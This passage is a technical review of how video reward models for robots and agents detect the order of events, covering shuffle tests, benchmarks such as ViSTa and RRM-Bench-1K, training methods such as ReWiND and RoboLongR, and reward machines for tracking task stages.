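Showing the models more frames hardly helped. Going from four frames to each model's maximum raised accuracy on shuffled clips by an average of 1.5 points. VideoReward improved to 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse.

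Li, He and colleagues also found that a reward model's rank on five published benchmarks did not predict its rank on Temporal Shuffle. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could exist. Still, a high rank did not guarantee a high score, since the models that led two of the benchmarks scored 53.1% and 48.5% on shuffled clips, ties excluded.

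Part of the reason, similar to the problem with easy captions, is that a reward model can do well on three of the benchmarks by recognising the style of a good generator. These benchmarks compare videos from different generators, some of which are much better than others. A simple rule that used only the identity of each clip's generator, not the video itself, predicted 74% to 78% of the human preferences. Even on TempCompass, a benchmark for understanding time, the reward models ranked in much the same order as on a test of prompt details.

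Li, He and colleagues then trained new reward models on 160,000 pairs made in the same way as their benchmark. One of them, IsoVRM-Q2, had the same design and started from the same 2-billion-parameter model as VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences. VideoReward scored 60.8% on Temporal Shuffle. IsoVRM-Q2 scored 84.9% on new prompts, and a version of VideoReward with the extra training scored 89.5%. IsoVRM-Q2's 24-point lead over a model with the same design is the best evidence here that the training pairs matter.

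But the new models may have learned to reject rearranged clips without learning the order of events. A rearranged clip jumps abruptly where its segments join, so a model can reject it by detecting the jumps. The original is also always the better clip, so the model never has to check the prompt for which event should come first. An agent that presses blue and then red produces a smooth video, which this training doesn't teach a model to reject.

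Test scores for the generators trained with these rewards support this concern. Li, He and colleagues tested them on the Motion Order Understanding category of VBench-2.0. The generator scored 19.9% before training with a reward model, 17.7% after training with IsoVRM-Q2, and 13.8% after training with the reward model that best detected shuffled clips. With 181 videos per generator, the decline could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

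### What a small shuffle effect can mean

If shuffling the frames barely changes a model's score, the video encoder may not represent order, the task may not require it, or the text encoder may give the same vector to descriptions of different orders. These problems need different solutions. For instance, a better video encoder can't help if "red before blue" and "blue before red" have the same text vector.

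Testing other models on the same clips can show whether order is useful for the task. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) compared eight vision-language models with two video-only classifiers on two collections of face videos. The classifiers had been trained on the same kind of clips. Shuffling the frames reduced the classifiers' F1 scores by 15% to 16%. Most of the vision-language models' scores changed by less than 5%, and the largest drop was 9%.

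The clips therefore seem to contain useful information about order that the vision-language models don't use. Two things weaken this conclusion. The classifiers were trained only on ordered clips, so some of their decline may come from shuffled video being unfamiliar. Training them on shuffled clips as well would show how much. Gemini 2.5 Flash also outscored one classifier on the first collection and both on the second, so a model can do well on this task with little use of order.

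Researchers can also test people to check whether a question depends on frame order, as *IsoVRBench* did. If people answer it just as well from shuffled frames, we can't tell from a model's score that doesn't change with shuffling whether the model represents order. Sadhu and Cooper point out that individual frames often show when they were taken. For example, a photograph of ashes must come after one of the fire, so shuffling the two hides little about their order.

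Shuffle tests can't isolate the text encoder, because they change only the video. That takes two clips and two descriptions. Let x_1 and x_2 be the vectors of the red-first and blue-first clips, and y_1 and y_2 the vectors of the matching instructions. A reward that follows both instructions needs x_1 · y_1 to be greater than x_2 · y_1, and x_2 · y_2 to be greater than x_1 · y_2. Adding these two conditions gives

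(x_1 − x_2) · (y_1 − y_2) > 0

This fails if the two clips have the same vector, as with MineCLIP's averaging version, or if the two instructions do, as with RoboCLIP's text encoder. It also fails if both pairs of vectors differ but the differences are at right angles to each other, so that the model represents order in the video and in the text without connecting the two.

The invented scores below show why all four combinations are necessary.

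| | "Red first" with red-first clip | "Red first" with blue-first clip | "Blue first" with red-first clip | "Blue first" with blue-first clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips have the same vector | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Instructions have the same vector | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Both differ, but at right angles | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Order in clip and text connected | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

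In the second and third rows, the red-first clip gets the higher reward whether the instruction is "red first" or "blue first". This is correct only for the first instruction, so a test with that instruction alone would count it as a success. In the first row, the "red first" caption scores higher whichever clip is shown, and a test with only the red-first clip would miss this.

If a model fails the four-way test, comparing its vectors can help locate the fault. If the two text vectors are the same, the text encoder is at fault. If the clip vectors differ slightly, a researcher can train a small classifier to predict which button came first from those vectors. If the classifier works on new clips, the video encoder has kept the order and the comparison with the text loses it. If the classifier fails, the order is probably missing from the video vector, though a different classifier might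 still find it.

Sadhu and Cooper propose tests that meet three conditions: rearranging the events changes the correct answer, the frames stay the same, and both versions are plausible. They did not run such a test. The two button episodes meet all three conditions, and neither has the visible jumps of a shuffled clip.

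## Testing vision-language rewards on sequential tasks

ViSTa, a 2024 dataset by Wybitul and colleagues, comes close to a test of this kind. Some of its problems contain videos of the same actions in different orders, and a model has to match each video with the right description, so a model that recognises every action can still fail if it mistakes their order.

### Same actions, different order

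ViSTa has more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 are set in a simulated home, more than 900 show real rooms and objects, and 53 come from Minecraft. A video's level, from 1 to 8, is the number of actions in it. A single action can take several steps. To "heat up an apple", for example, the agent puts it in a microwave, turns the microwave on, waits and takes the apple out.

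The researchers grouped the videos into problem sets. For each video, a model scores every description in the set, and the description with the highest score is its answer. Above level 1, there are two kinds of set:

- A general problem has eight or nine videos. Some begin with the same steps as a base video and then diverge, while others differ from the start, so the objects and actions often vary.
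- A permutation problem has two or three videos of the same actions in different orders. The researchers left out orders that make no sense, such as putting an object down before picking it up.

In one video from a permutation problem, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up again. In another from the same set, someone picks the fork up from the sink, puts it back and then turns the water on.

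These two videos are easier to distinguish than the two button episodes because one ends with the fork in a hand and the other with the fork in the sink. The videos in a permutation problem contain the same actions but not necessarily the same frames, so a model could sometimes solve the problem from a single frame. Success on such a problem is therefore weaker evidence that a model understands order than success on the button episodes would be.

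### How scores become answers

Wybitul and colleagues adjusted the raw scores before comparing them, which greatly improved the results. Write s(v, k) for a model's score for video v and description k. They first turned each video's scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(v, k) = exp(s(v, k)) / Σ exp(s(v, i))

The sum is over all descriptions i in the set. They then standardised the shares for each description, using their mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k across the videos:

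final score = (p(v, k) − μ_k) / σ_k

Standardising each description's scores across the videos corrects for descriptions that score highly with every video. Suppose a set contains the two button videos, and a model gives the red-first video 0.30 for "red first" and 0.25 for "blue first". It gives the blue-first video 0.29 and 0.27 for the same descriptions. The raw scores match both videos to "red first". But "blue first" scores higher with the blue-first video than with the red-first video, and "red first" scores lower, so the standardised scores match both videos correctly.

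With two videos and two descriptions, standardising gives each video a different answer unless there is a tie. The model gets both right when the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two incorrect ones. For a model that compares vectors, this is the inequality from the four-way test. Satisfying this inequality isn't enough for a reward to follow both instructions, as the invented scores below show.

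| | "Red first" | "Blue first" |
|---|---|---|
| Red-first video | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Blue-first video | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The model matches both videos correctly, even without standardising, because each scores highest with its own description. But an agent with the instruction "blue first" would earn 0.29 for pressing red first and only 0.27 for pressing blue first. Correct matching doesn't rule this out because it only compares descriptions of the same video, while reinforcement learning compares different episodes under the same instruction.

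Standardising a video's score also requires scores for other videos in the set. Training would therefore require a suitable collection of reference episodes, and the agent's behaviour would keep changing relative to those episodes.

### Results on ViSTa

Wybitul and colleagues tested three models. CLIP received 32 frames and averaged their vectors, ViCLIP received 8, and GPT-4o received 16. GPT-4o first described the frames in words, then compared those descriptions with the possible answers in a separate conversation that did not include the frames. The researchers told it in the prompt that the kinds of actions and their order mattered most.

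All three models recognised objects well at level 1. CLIP and ViCLIP were worse at judging an object's condition, such as whether a lamp was on, and poor at judging whether someone had carried out an action correctly. GPT-4o did better but struggled with complex actions like heating and cooling.

The results for longer videos differed sharply between the two kinds of problem:

| Model | General problems | Permutation problems |
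|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Held up from two actions to eight | Barely above the baseline |
| ViCLIP | Declined on longer videos | Barely above the baseline |
| GPT-4o | Held up from two actions to eight | Fell after four actions, to about half its initial score at eight |

CLIP averages its frames, so its score on general problems did not depend on their order. Recognising the objects is often enough to pick the right description, as it is with easy captions in training. Giving CLIP more frames improved its results on these problems. Even with only eight frames, it beat ViCLIP, which takes video directly. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's larger size.

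Performance on general problems is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could reward an ordered goal. If ViSTa had contained only general problems, CLIP would have seemed reasonably good at evaluating eight-step tasks.

Even the small lead over the baseline on permutation problems may not reflect any understanding of order. The measure is macro F1, which averages a separate F1 score for each description. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

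F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The baseline always gives the same answer, which scores a macro F1 of about 0.17 with three videos and three descriptions. Assigning the descriptions to the videos at random scores 0.33 on average, so a model can beat the baseline by guessing.

GPT-4o's decline is harder to interpret. At level 8, its 16 frames average two per action, so some actions may not appear in them. It kept its score on general problems with the same number of frames, but it could solve those even if the frames omitted several steps. Testing it with more frames per action would help distinguish missing evidence from errors in tracking order.

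The decline also comes mainly from the simulated home, which had 33 permutation problems at each level from 3 to 8, while the real-world videos had eight at each level they covered. Wybitul and colleagues saw no large drop on longer real-world tasks, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

### How far ViSTa applies to rewards

Wybitul and colleagues concluded that these models were not ready to supervise sequential tasks. This is a fair conclusion about CLIP and ViCLIP, which failed even to choose among a few fixed descriptions. But the researchers did not train any agents. An agent would search for whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour nobody had filmed, so even a perfect result on ViSTa would not show how a reward would work in training.

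The researchers made the longer simulated-home videos by joining short clips from different recordings, so objects and backgrounds can change suddenly. They expected models that sample few frames to miss these jumps, but a model that samples more might notice them. Joining clips can also remove visible traces of an earlier step. For example, a clip filmed with the tap off could follow one in which someone turns it on.

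The Minecraft results provide little evidence about MineCLIP's main setting, because only 21 of the 53 videos show more than one action and none shows more than three. Simulated scenes were generally harder than real ones. In a small comparison with closely matched scenes, every model made at least one mistake on the simulated videos and none on the nine real ones. This matters for rewards because agents often train in simulators.

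### Newer models on robot videos

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they are still worse at ordering events than at recognising scenes. In *RoboChrono*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 34,713 questions about 39 handling tasks, such as stacking and packing. The 1,816 videos mostly show robots under human control, and every attempt shown succeeded.

Two of the seven question types make a useful comparison. In Frame Matching, the model gets a description or picture of a moment and picks the candidate frame that shows it. In Frame Ordering, the model gets several frames and picks their order. Both offer four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

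| Model | Frame Matching | Frame Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 68.3% |
| RynnBrain1.1-122B | 95.4% | 32.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 92.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.7% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24.5% | 49.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than the other models on the ordering questions, but it still got nearly a third of them wrong. Apart from Astra and Gemini, every model scored between 20% and 36%. Gemini had the second-best ordering score despite matching frames no better than chance, so the two abilities don't always improve together.

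Wu and colleagues also tested five open models without any pictures. The models' ordering score fell only from 29.4% to 27.5%, which suggests that they had made little use of the pictures. Their accuracy at predicting the robot's next action also barely changed, falling from 40.0% to 39.3%. Recognising the current action depended much more on the pictures, and accuracy on that task fell from 62.6% to 40.5%.

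In Frame Ordering, the model receives frames out of context and has to work out their order from what they show, such as an object on the table in one and in a box in another. This differs from watching a video and remembering what happened first. No model could order pictures of the red and blue buttons held down, because neither picture shows which was pressed first. A high score may therefore reflect knowledge of how tasks usually go, which misled GPT-4o on rearranged videos.

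### Why a clock can pass a progress test

Many recent robot rewards are progress rewards, which estimate how much of a task the robot has completed so far. Researchers often test them on successful demonstrations by checking whether later frames get higher scores. The usual measure is value-order correlation, or VOC. In its rank form, with no tied scores, it is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames and d_i is the difference between frame i's position in the video and the rank of its score. If every frame scores higher than the one before, all the differences are zero and VOC is 1. If every frame scores lower, VOC is −1.

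The formula contains no information about the task. A program that ignores the images and reports the fraction of the video elapsed gets a perfect score, because its output always rises. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a program as a control in its RRM-Bench-1K collection of 1,117 robot videos, using a version of VOC that measures linear correlation instead of rank correlation. The program scored 1.000, higher than any real reward model, but never detected a loss of progress.

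The test fails because time and progress increase together in a successful demonstration. Playing the video backwards can separate them. If a robot opens a cupboard, the reversed video shows the cupboard closing, so a score that follows the scene should fall, while a score that tracks only elapsed time still rises. A model with a VOC near 1 on the original video and near −1 on the reversed one must therefore be using the images.

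The table compares the correct progress with a clock in five short episodes. The scores are invented.

| Episode | Correct progress | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard opens | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Same video reversed | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Book put on shelf, then knocked off | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Red button, then blue | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
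| Same button video reversed | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The reversed-video check has two weaknesses for ordered goals. First, a model that scores each frame separately can pass it, since reversing the cupboard video also reverses the scores, but the sum of those scores is the same whatever the order of the frames. Second, the check can reject a correct score. The reversed button video shows the robot pressing blue and then red. Pressing red completes the first half of the task, so progress should rise to 0.5 at that point.

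### Training on pairs of moments

*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), by the RoboBrain team at the research institute BAAI, describes a model that learns about backward changes directly. Its training examples compare a "before" moment with an "after" moment, which can come from either direction in the video. Write Φ for the progress at each moment, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. The model learns to predict a number called the hop:

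forward hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before)

backward hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before

Going from 40% to 70% complete is a hop of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance. Going from 70% back to 40% is a hop of about −0.43, because it loses 43% of the progress so far. A reward that always rises with time would get every backward example wrong.

The labels still assume that progress rises steadily through each demonstration. The team divides a demonstration into stages using key moments that people have marked. It takes the same number of frames from each stage, so that a slow stage doesn't count for more than a fast one, and then sets Φ by each frame's position in time among the sampled frames.

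To estimate progress, the model compares the current frame with both the start and the goal. The team calls the two estimates forward-anchored and backward-anchored, though neither requires playing the video backwards:

Φ_forward = hop from start to now

Φ_backward = 1 + hop from goal to now

The two estimates contradict each other in the two-button task because the start and goal images are the same, with both buttons up. The model makes the same comparison twice and gets the same hop, so the second estimate is always exactly 1 higher than the first. When the robot is at rest and the hop is 0, the first estimate of progress is 0% and the second is 100%.

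The team designed a check for such disagreements because they often mean the agent has reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward is unreliable. The larger the disagreement, the less the recorded progress changes. In the button task, this check could fail to record progress even when the agent is doing everything right.

The RoboBrain team also tested its own model on videos from six sources. The real-robot videos came from AgiBot, DROID and Galaxea, the simulated ones from LIBERO and RoboCasa, and the human ones from EgoDex. The team lists all of these except Galaxea as sources of training data for progress estimation. Even if the test videos were separate from the training videos, good results on familiar collections would be weak evidence that the model works on new robots and tasks.

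### When the robot undoes its work

RRM-Bench-1K is an independent test of similar models, including Robo-Dopamine, from which *RoboBrain 2.5* takes its method of labelling progress. Liang and colleagues collected videos of robots acting on their own across 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. People marked when each part of a task succeeded, failed or came undone. The researchers turned these marks into a progress score that falls when a completed part comes undone.

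They tested 27 evaluators, their term for models that judge robot behaviour. Nineteen were built for this purpose, seven were general vision-language models, and one chose among fixed answers. For each one-second step in which true progress changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. An unchanged score counted as a miss.

About 90% of the 17,381 changes were rises, so always answering "rising" is right nine times out of ten. This rule earned a macro F1 of 0.474 and beat half of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with a single camera. The 1,702 falls are more informative:

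| Cause of the fall | Number |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt ended | 863 |
| The robot dropped or failed to release something | 704 |
| An achieved condition was later lost | 66 |
| The robot put something in the wrong place | 54 |
| An action finished without its effect | 15 |

The Persistence/Reversal suite focuses on conditions that are met and then lost, as in the drawer episode where the robot puts the object in and then takes it out. In one of the benchmark's videos, a robot putting books away knocks over the shelf, and true progress drops to zero. Scores from five of the nine evaluators that the researchers plotted fell to 0.05 or below, but PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

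The table shows how often four specialised evaluators detected a lost condition. The middle column shows how often each evaluator predicted a fall overall, because one that often predicts falls will catch some by chance. Its figures are derived from the published results.

| Evaluator | Lost conditions detected | Falls predicted overall | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 68% | 33% | 0.605 |
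| Robometer | 55% | 15% | 0.832 |
| VLAC-Cut | 15% | 9% | 0.695 |
| RoboReward | 0% | about 2% | 0.807 |

Robo-Dopamine and Robometer clearly responded to these losses, though Robo-Dopamine missed 32% of them and Robometer 45%. RoboReward missed every one despite its high VOC. Its 1-to-5 episode grade stayed the same in 73% of steps, so it was too coarse to register most changes. VLAC-Cut detected falls in general better than the other single-camera specialists, but it rarely detected this kind.

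All 66 falls come from only seven executions, so the percentages could change considerably with more examples. The ranking of Robo-Dopamine and Robometer is especially uncertain. We can be more confident that RoboReward fails, because it also missed about 96% of falls across the whole benchmark.

Withdrawing credit whenever a scene returns to an earlier state would be wrong for some tasks. A robot told to shelve a book must leave it there, but a button it was told to press doesn't have to stay down. Liang and colleagues handled this by writing a rule for each part of a task. Credit for a placement ends when the robot undoes it, while credit for a required action remains after the robot moves on. A reward model would have to infer from the instruction which kind of credit applies.

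### Errors that look like progress

Mistakes in following the instruction were harder to detect than physical accidents. When a robot put something in the wrong place, the general models were hardly more likely to predict a fall than at any other time. They detected between 0% and 35% of these falls, depending on the model and on whether it was given two frames or the whole video. Specialised evaluators detected them more often, but none detected more than half.

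The suite that contains these errors also includes skipped prerequisites. On this suite, 19 of 26 evaluators did worse than always answering "rising". But the suite mixes order errors with wrong objects and wrong destinations, so the result can't show how well any evaluator detects order alone. The order-swap test in *RoboLongR* tests that more directly.

Another problem, which applies to the drawer, arose when the camera missed a step. In one successful video, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front view but 0.04 from the robot's wrist camera, which missed the placement. A low score is safer than credit for an unseen step, but it would discourage an agent from doing the task correctly. None of the evaluators could report that the view was insufficient.

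The models did much better at comparing whole attempts. Liang and colleagues used the final scores to choose the most complete attempt at each of 28 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores identified it 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Although RoboReward missed many falls, it was also useful here. Of the 10% of attempts it ranked highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

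A reward model can therefore be good enough to select recordings but still guide an agent poorly during an attempt. Someone choosing demonstrations for a robot to copy could use RoboReward to remove many failures. But an agent that received RoboReward's score at every step could knock over the shelf and still keep the reward it had earned for the books.

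## Adding order through training and stage tracking

Successful demonstrations never show a robot undoing its work or doing steps in the wrong order, so training on them alone doesn't teach a reward model to lower its score when either happens. Researchers can easily make examples of these mistakes by editing successful recordings. They can also leave the vision model unchanged and track completed steps in a separate program.

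### Playing demonstrations backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a progress reward on edited videos. The model takes an instruction and the frames so far, and predicts how much of the task is complete. In a demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. If the video and the instruction don't match, the target is 0 for every frame.

With these targets alone, the model could learn to act as a clock that runs whenever the video fits the instruction. ReWiND therefore also trains on rewound videos. It cuts a demonstration at a random frame i and adds the k frames before the cut in reverse:

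o_1, …, o_i, o_{i−1}, …, o_{i−k}

The targets rise to i/T and then fall through (i−1)/T, (i−2)/T and so on. If a 10-frame demonstration is cut at frame 6 and rewound by three frames, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. When the cut comes just after a robot grasps a cup, the rewound part looks as if the robot is dropping the cup.

ReWiND also makes it harder for the model to score a video by elapsed time alone. A transformer usually receives a position code for every frame, but ReWiND gives one only to the first frame. When the researchers coded every frame, the scores rose more steadily in successful videos of new tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79. But the model got worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The drawback of coding only the first frame is that it gives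 up the most direct way to give a transformer the order of the frames.

Rewinding greatly improved the ranking of attempts. Without it, the correlation was 0.56. On the same test, the best alternative, a fine-tuned version of LIV (an image-based reward pretrained on kitchen videos), scored 0.47, and RoboCLIP scored 0.00.

Agents trained with the reward reached 79% success on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate of agents trained with the next-best reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Besides the learned reward, the agents received a bonus for each true success, which a person judged in the real-robot tasks.

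In the two-button task, rewinding gives the training videos no example of the most important mistake, which is pressing blue before red. A demonstration might have five frames: rest, red, rest, blue, rest. Every rewound version begins correctly, so the blue button is never pressed before the red one.

Rewinding can give the same sequence of frames two different targets. In the demonstration, the first three frames are rest, red, rest, and the target for the third is 0.6. If the robot's arm is out of view, cutting at the red frame and rewinding by one frame produces the same three pictures, with a target of 0.2 for the third. If both versions are equally common in training, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.4, which is also the target for the red frame. The model then learns not to reward the step after the red press, because releasing the button looks the same as losing progress.

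### Swapping whole stages

RoboLongR adds the missing kind of mistake, in which steps happen in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues cut each simulated demonstration into segments, take three neighbouring ones, and swap the second and third. Each segment still plays forwards. In the drawer task, the edited video can show the robot opening the drawer, closing it, and then placing the object.

The targets stay the same until the first displaced step, t*, and are zero from then on:

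new target = y_t if t < t*, and 0 if t ≥ t*

In the first round of training, the target y_t is (t/T)². If the drawer demonstration has three stages of 10 frames each, the target reaches about 0.11 at the end of the first stage. In the original video, it then rises to 1. In the edited video, it drops to 0 and stays there even while the robot puts the object in the drawer, because that step now comes too late.

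The program divides the videos into segments automatically. The first round of training uses equal pieces. The program then looks for points where the model's predicted progress changes pace sharply, cuts the videos there, and trains the model again on the new pieces. These cuts may not match the steps a person would name, so a swap may also split a single action.

A model can detect a wrong order only if it has a record of the earlier steps. RoboLongR's transformer relates frames within a 100-frame span, but a simulated episode can last 500 steps. A recurrent module therefore carries a summary from one block of frames to the next, starting from zero in each new episode. This memory could in principle retain the fact that the red button was pressed long after the button has sprung back.

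Chen and colleagues tested the reward on 180 successful demonstrations, ten from each of 18 tasks left out of its training. They made edited versions of each and measured how far the average score fell. For comparison, they retrained ReWiND on the same recordings using ReWiND's training method.

| Edit to the demonstration | ReWiND: fall in score | RoboLongR: fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of it played backwards | 0.36 | 0.39 |
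| Stages swapped | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| One stage replaced with the same stage from another success | 0.03 | 0.05 |

ReWiND responded strongly to rewound videos but hardly at all to swapped stages. It scored the original above the swapped version in 55% of pairs (99 of 180), which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance. RoboLongR did so in 90%. ReWiND's training on rewound videos did not carry over to swapped stages.

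The bottom row is a useful control because replacing a stage also creates joins in the video. RoboLongR's score barely changed there, so it does not simply give low scores to every edited recording. However, a replacement stage must start and end in conditions that fit the rest of the video, whereas the swapped drawer video jumps from a shut drawer to an open one. RoboLongR may partly be detecting such jumps, which a real robot doing things in the wrong order doesn't produce. Some of the test swaps also exchanged neighbouring segments, as the training swaps did.

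Another weakness of the 90% figure is that half of the pairs came from tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table. RoboLongR must have scored the original higher in at least 72 of these 90 pairs, even if it ranked all the other pairs correctly. Some of the swapped versions may have shown an acceptable order, in which case the test counted RoboLongR as correct when it unfairly scored them lower.

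The training method makes such penalties likely. If the task is to press both buttons in either order, and the demonstration shows red pressed first, a swap can produce a video in which blue is pressed first and the targets are zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zero targets can penalise valid orders and successful recoveries from mistakes. A person who knows the task could prevent this by listing the permitted orders, but then the method would need more than demonstrations.

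### From better scores to better policies

To test whether the reward improves behaviour, Chen and colleagues first trained a policy for each of the 18 tasks to imitate 20 demonstrations. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using a different reward in each comparison. The table gives average success rates, with tasks grouped by how strictly they constrain the order.

| Reward after imitation | All 18 tasks | Nine tasks with strong prerequisites | Nine tasks with a flexible order |
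|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| True success only | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| LIV | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

RoboLongR beat ReWiND on every task, and its lead was larger on tasks where later steps depended on earlier ones. We would expect this if the reward had learned something about order, though those tasks also require different movements from the others.

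Training with LIV left the policies worse than they had been at the start. LIV scores the current image against the instruction, so it has no record of earlier steps, but this is only one possible reason for the result. LIV was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues used it without training it on robot tasks like these. They also rescaled its scores within each episode so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, which means that even a complete failure contains a frame with the maximum score.

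Removing stage swaps from RoboLongR lowered average success from 31.8% to 24.3%. This 7.5-point drop was the largest from removing any component. Removing the recurrent memory lowered success by only 2.9 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on remembering events beyond the transformer's own span.

RoboLongR also used a correction that ReWiND lacked. Whenever three attempts in a row failed despite reaching a score above 0.65, the program trained the reward model to give those attempts zero throughout. Without this correction, success was 28.4%, still above ReWiND's 22.6%. The correction can also wrongly lower the score for parts of a failed attempt that the robot did properly.

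RoboLongR also gives the agent an incentive to stop just short of the goal, because it rewards predicted progress at every step and ends the episode when the robot succeeds. Suppose the robot has nearly finished the task and 300 steps remain. Completing the task gives a reward of about 1, while waiting at a score of 0.9 for all 300 steps gives a total of about 86, even with Chen and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. The correction discourages waiting once it has led to repeated failures, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

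The success rates don't show whether RoboLongR would enforce an order that isn't physically required. In the tasks with strong prerequisites, the robot must open the drawer before putting something in it, and must place the lower blocks before the ones they support. Pressing buttons in a specified order was one of the 88 tasks used to train the reward, but it wasn't one of the 18 used to test policies.

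On a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40. The judge watched the videos without knowing which method had produced them. The difference was largest for storing an object in a drawer, where RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2. Ten trials per task are too few to say much about any single task, but RoboLongR's overall lead is substantial.

Chen and colleagues also scored recordings of real failures in which the robot had skipped a required step. RoboLongR separated these from successes more clearly than ReWiND did, especially in the drawer, cup-stacking and arch-building tasks. The recordings are better evidence that the model responds to missing steps than the 180 pairs are, because they have no artificial joins. But they are only a few illustrations, and in the board-wiping failure the score still rose somewhat near the end as the board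 began to look clean.

### A memory outside the vision model

A stage tracker is a memory outside the vision model that records which steps are done and which comes next. The vision model then only has to detect individual events, which even a single-frame model can do for some tasks.

The reward machine is a precise form of stage tracker. Toro Icarte and colleagues define its simple version by five things:

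- a finite set of working states, U
- a starting state, u_0
- a set of final states, F, which end the task
- a rule, δ_u(u, σ), that gives the next state
- a rule, δ_r(u, σ), that gives the reward

Here u is the current state and σ is the set of events that are true at the current step. A labelling function computes σ from what has just happened in the environment. For the buttons, the labelling function could be an image model that outputs "red down" or "blue down" whenever its score for that description passes a cutoff.

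Three states are then enough for red-then-blue:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for red | Red down | Waiting for blue | 0 |
| Waiting for red | Anything else | Waiting for red | 0 |
| Waiting for blue | Blue down | Done | 1 |
| Waiting for blue | Anything else | Waiting for blue | 0 |

If the agent presses red and then blue, it earns 1. If it presses blue and then red, it earns 0, because the blue press doesn't advance the machine, the red press does, and the episode ends without another blue press. Pressing red twice or holding it down also earns 0.

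The machine can give a reward of 1 for a picture of the blue button down when it is in one state and 0 for the same picture when it is in another, which a sum of frame scores cannot do. The detector still works from single frames, but the reward also depends on the machine's state.

The table would also accept the sequence blue, red, blue. If an early blue press should count as a failure, the designer can add a fourth state that ends the episode without reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this in their coffee task for when the agent breaks a decoration.

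The machine moves forward much like the pointer in ordered matching to a demonstration, but the designer can also include alternative paths. One machine in the paper rewards an agent for bringing both coffee and mail to an office. From the start, getting the coffee leads to one state and getting the mail leads to another. From either state, getting the other item leads to a shared state in which the agent only has to deliver both. For five steps in any order, a machine needs at most 32 states, one for each set of completed steps, instead of 120 recordings, one for each order.

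A machine with a finite set of states can check for three presses, or for thirty, but not for "press blue as many times as you pressed red" when the number has no upper limit. Most household tasks don't need unbounded counting. The difficult parts are more likely to be writing down the states and finding a reliable detector for each event.

### Learning with a reward machine

The policy receives the machine's state along with the image. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the machine can also speed up learning. Suppose the agent presses blue when the machine's state requires red. The training program can calculate the reward that press would have earned if the state had required blue, and store the result as an additional experience. The agent therefore learns how to press blue even from attempts in the wrong order.

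A second technique gives feedback before the task is complete. It assigns each state a value Φ and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This change doesn't affect which policy is best. One way to choose Φ is to use the reward still available from each machine state if the right events came at once. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 while waiting for red, 1 while waiting for blue and 0 when the task is done. A step without progress then gives a reward of −0.09 in the first state and −0.1 in the second, while each correct press gives 0. The agent gets a signal at every step, and the reward still depends on the order of the presses.

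### When the detector is wrong

All of this assumes the events are detected correctly. If the image model wrongly outputs "red down" once, the machine moves to "waiting for blue" and stays there. The agent can then earn the full reward by pressing blue alone. Later frames cannot correct the mistake, because a picture with both buttons up is consistent with either state.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If the detector makes a false report with probability p in each frame, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in N frames is

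1 − (1 − p)^N

| False reports per frame | Chance of at least one in 100 frames | Chance of at least one in 500 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |

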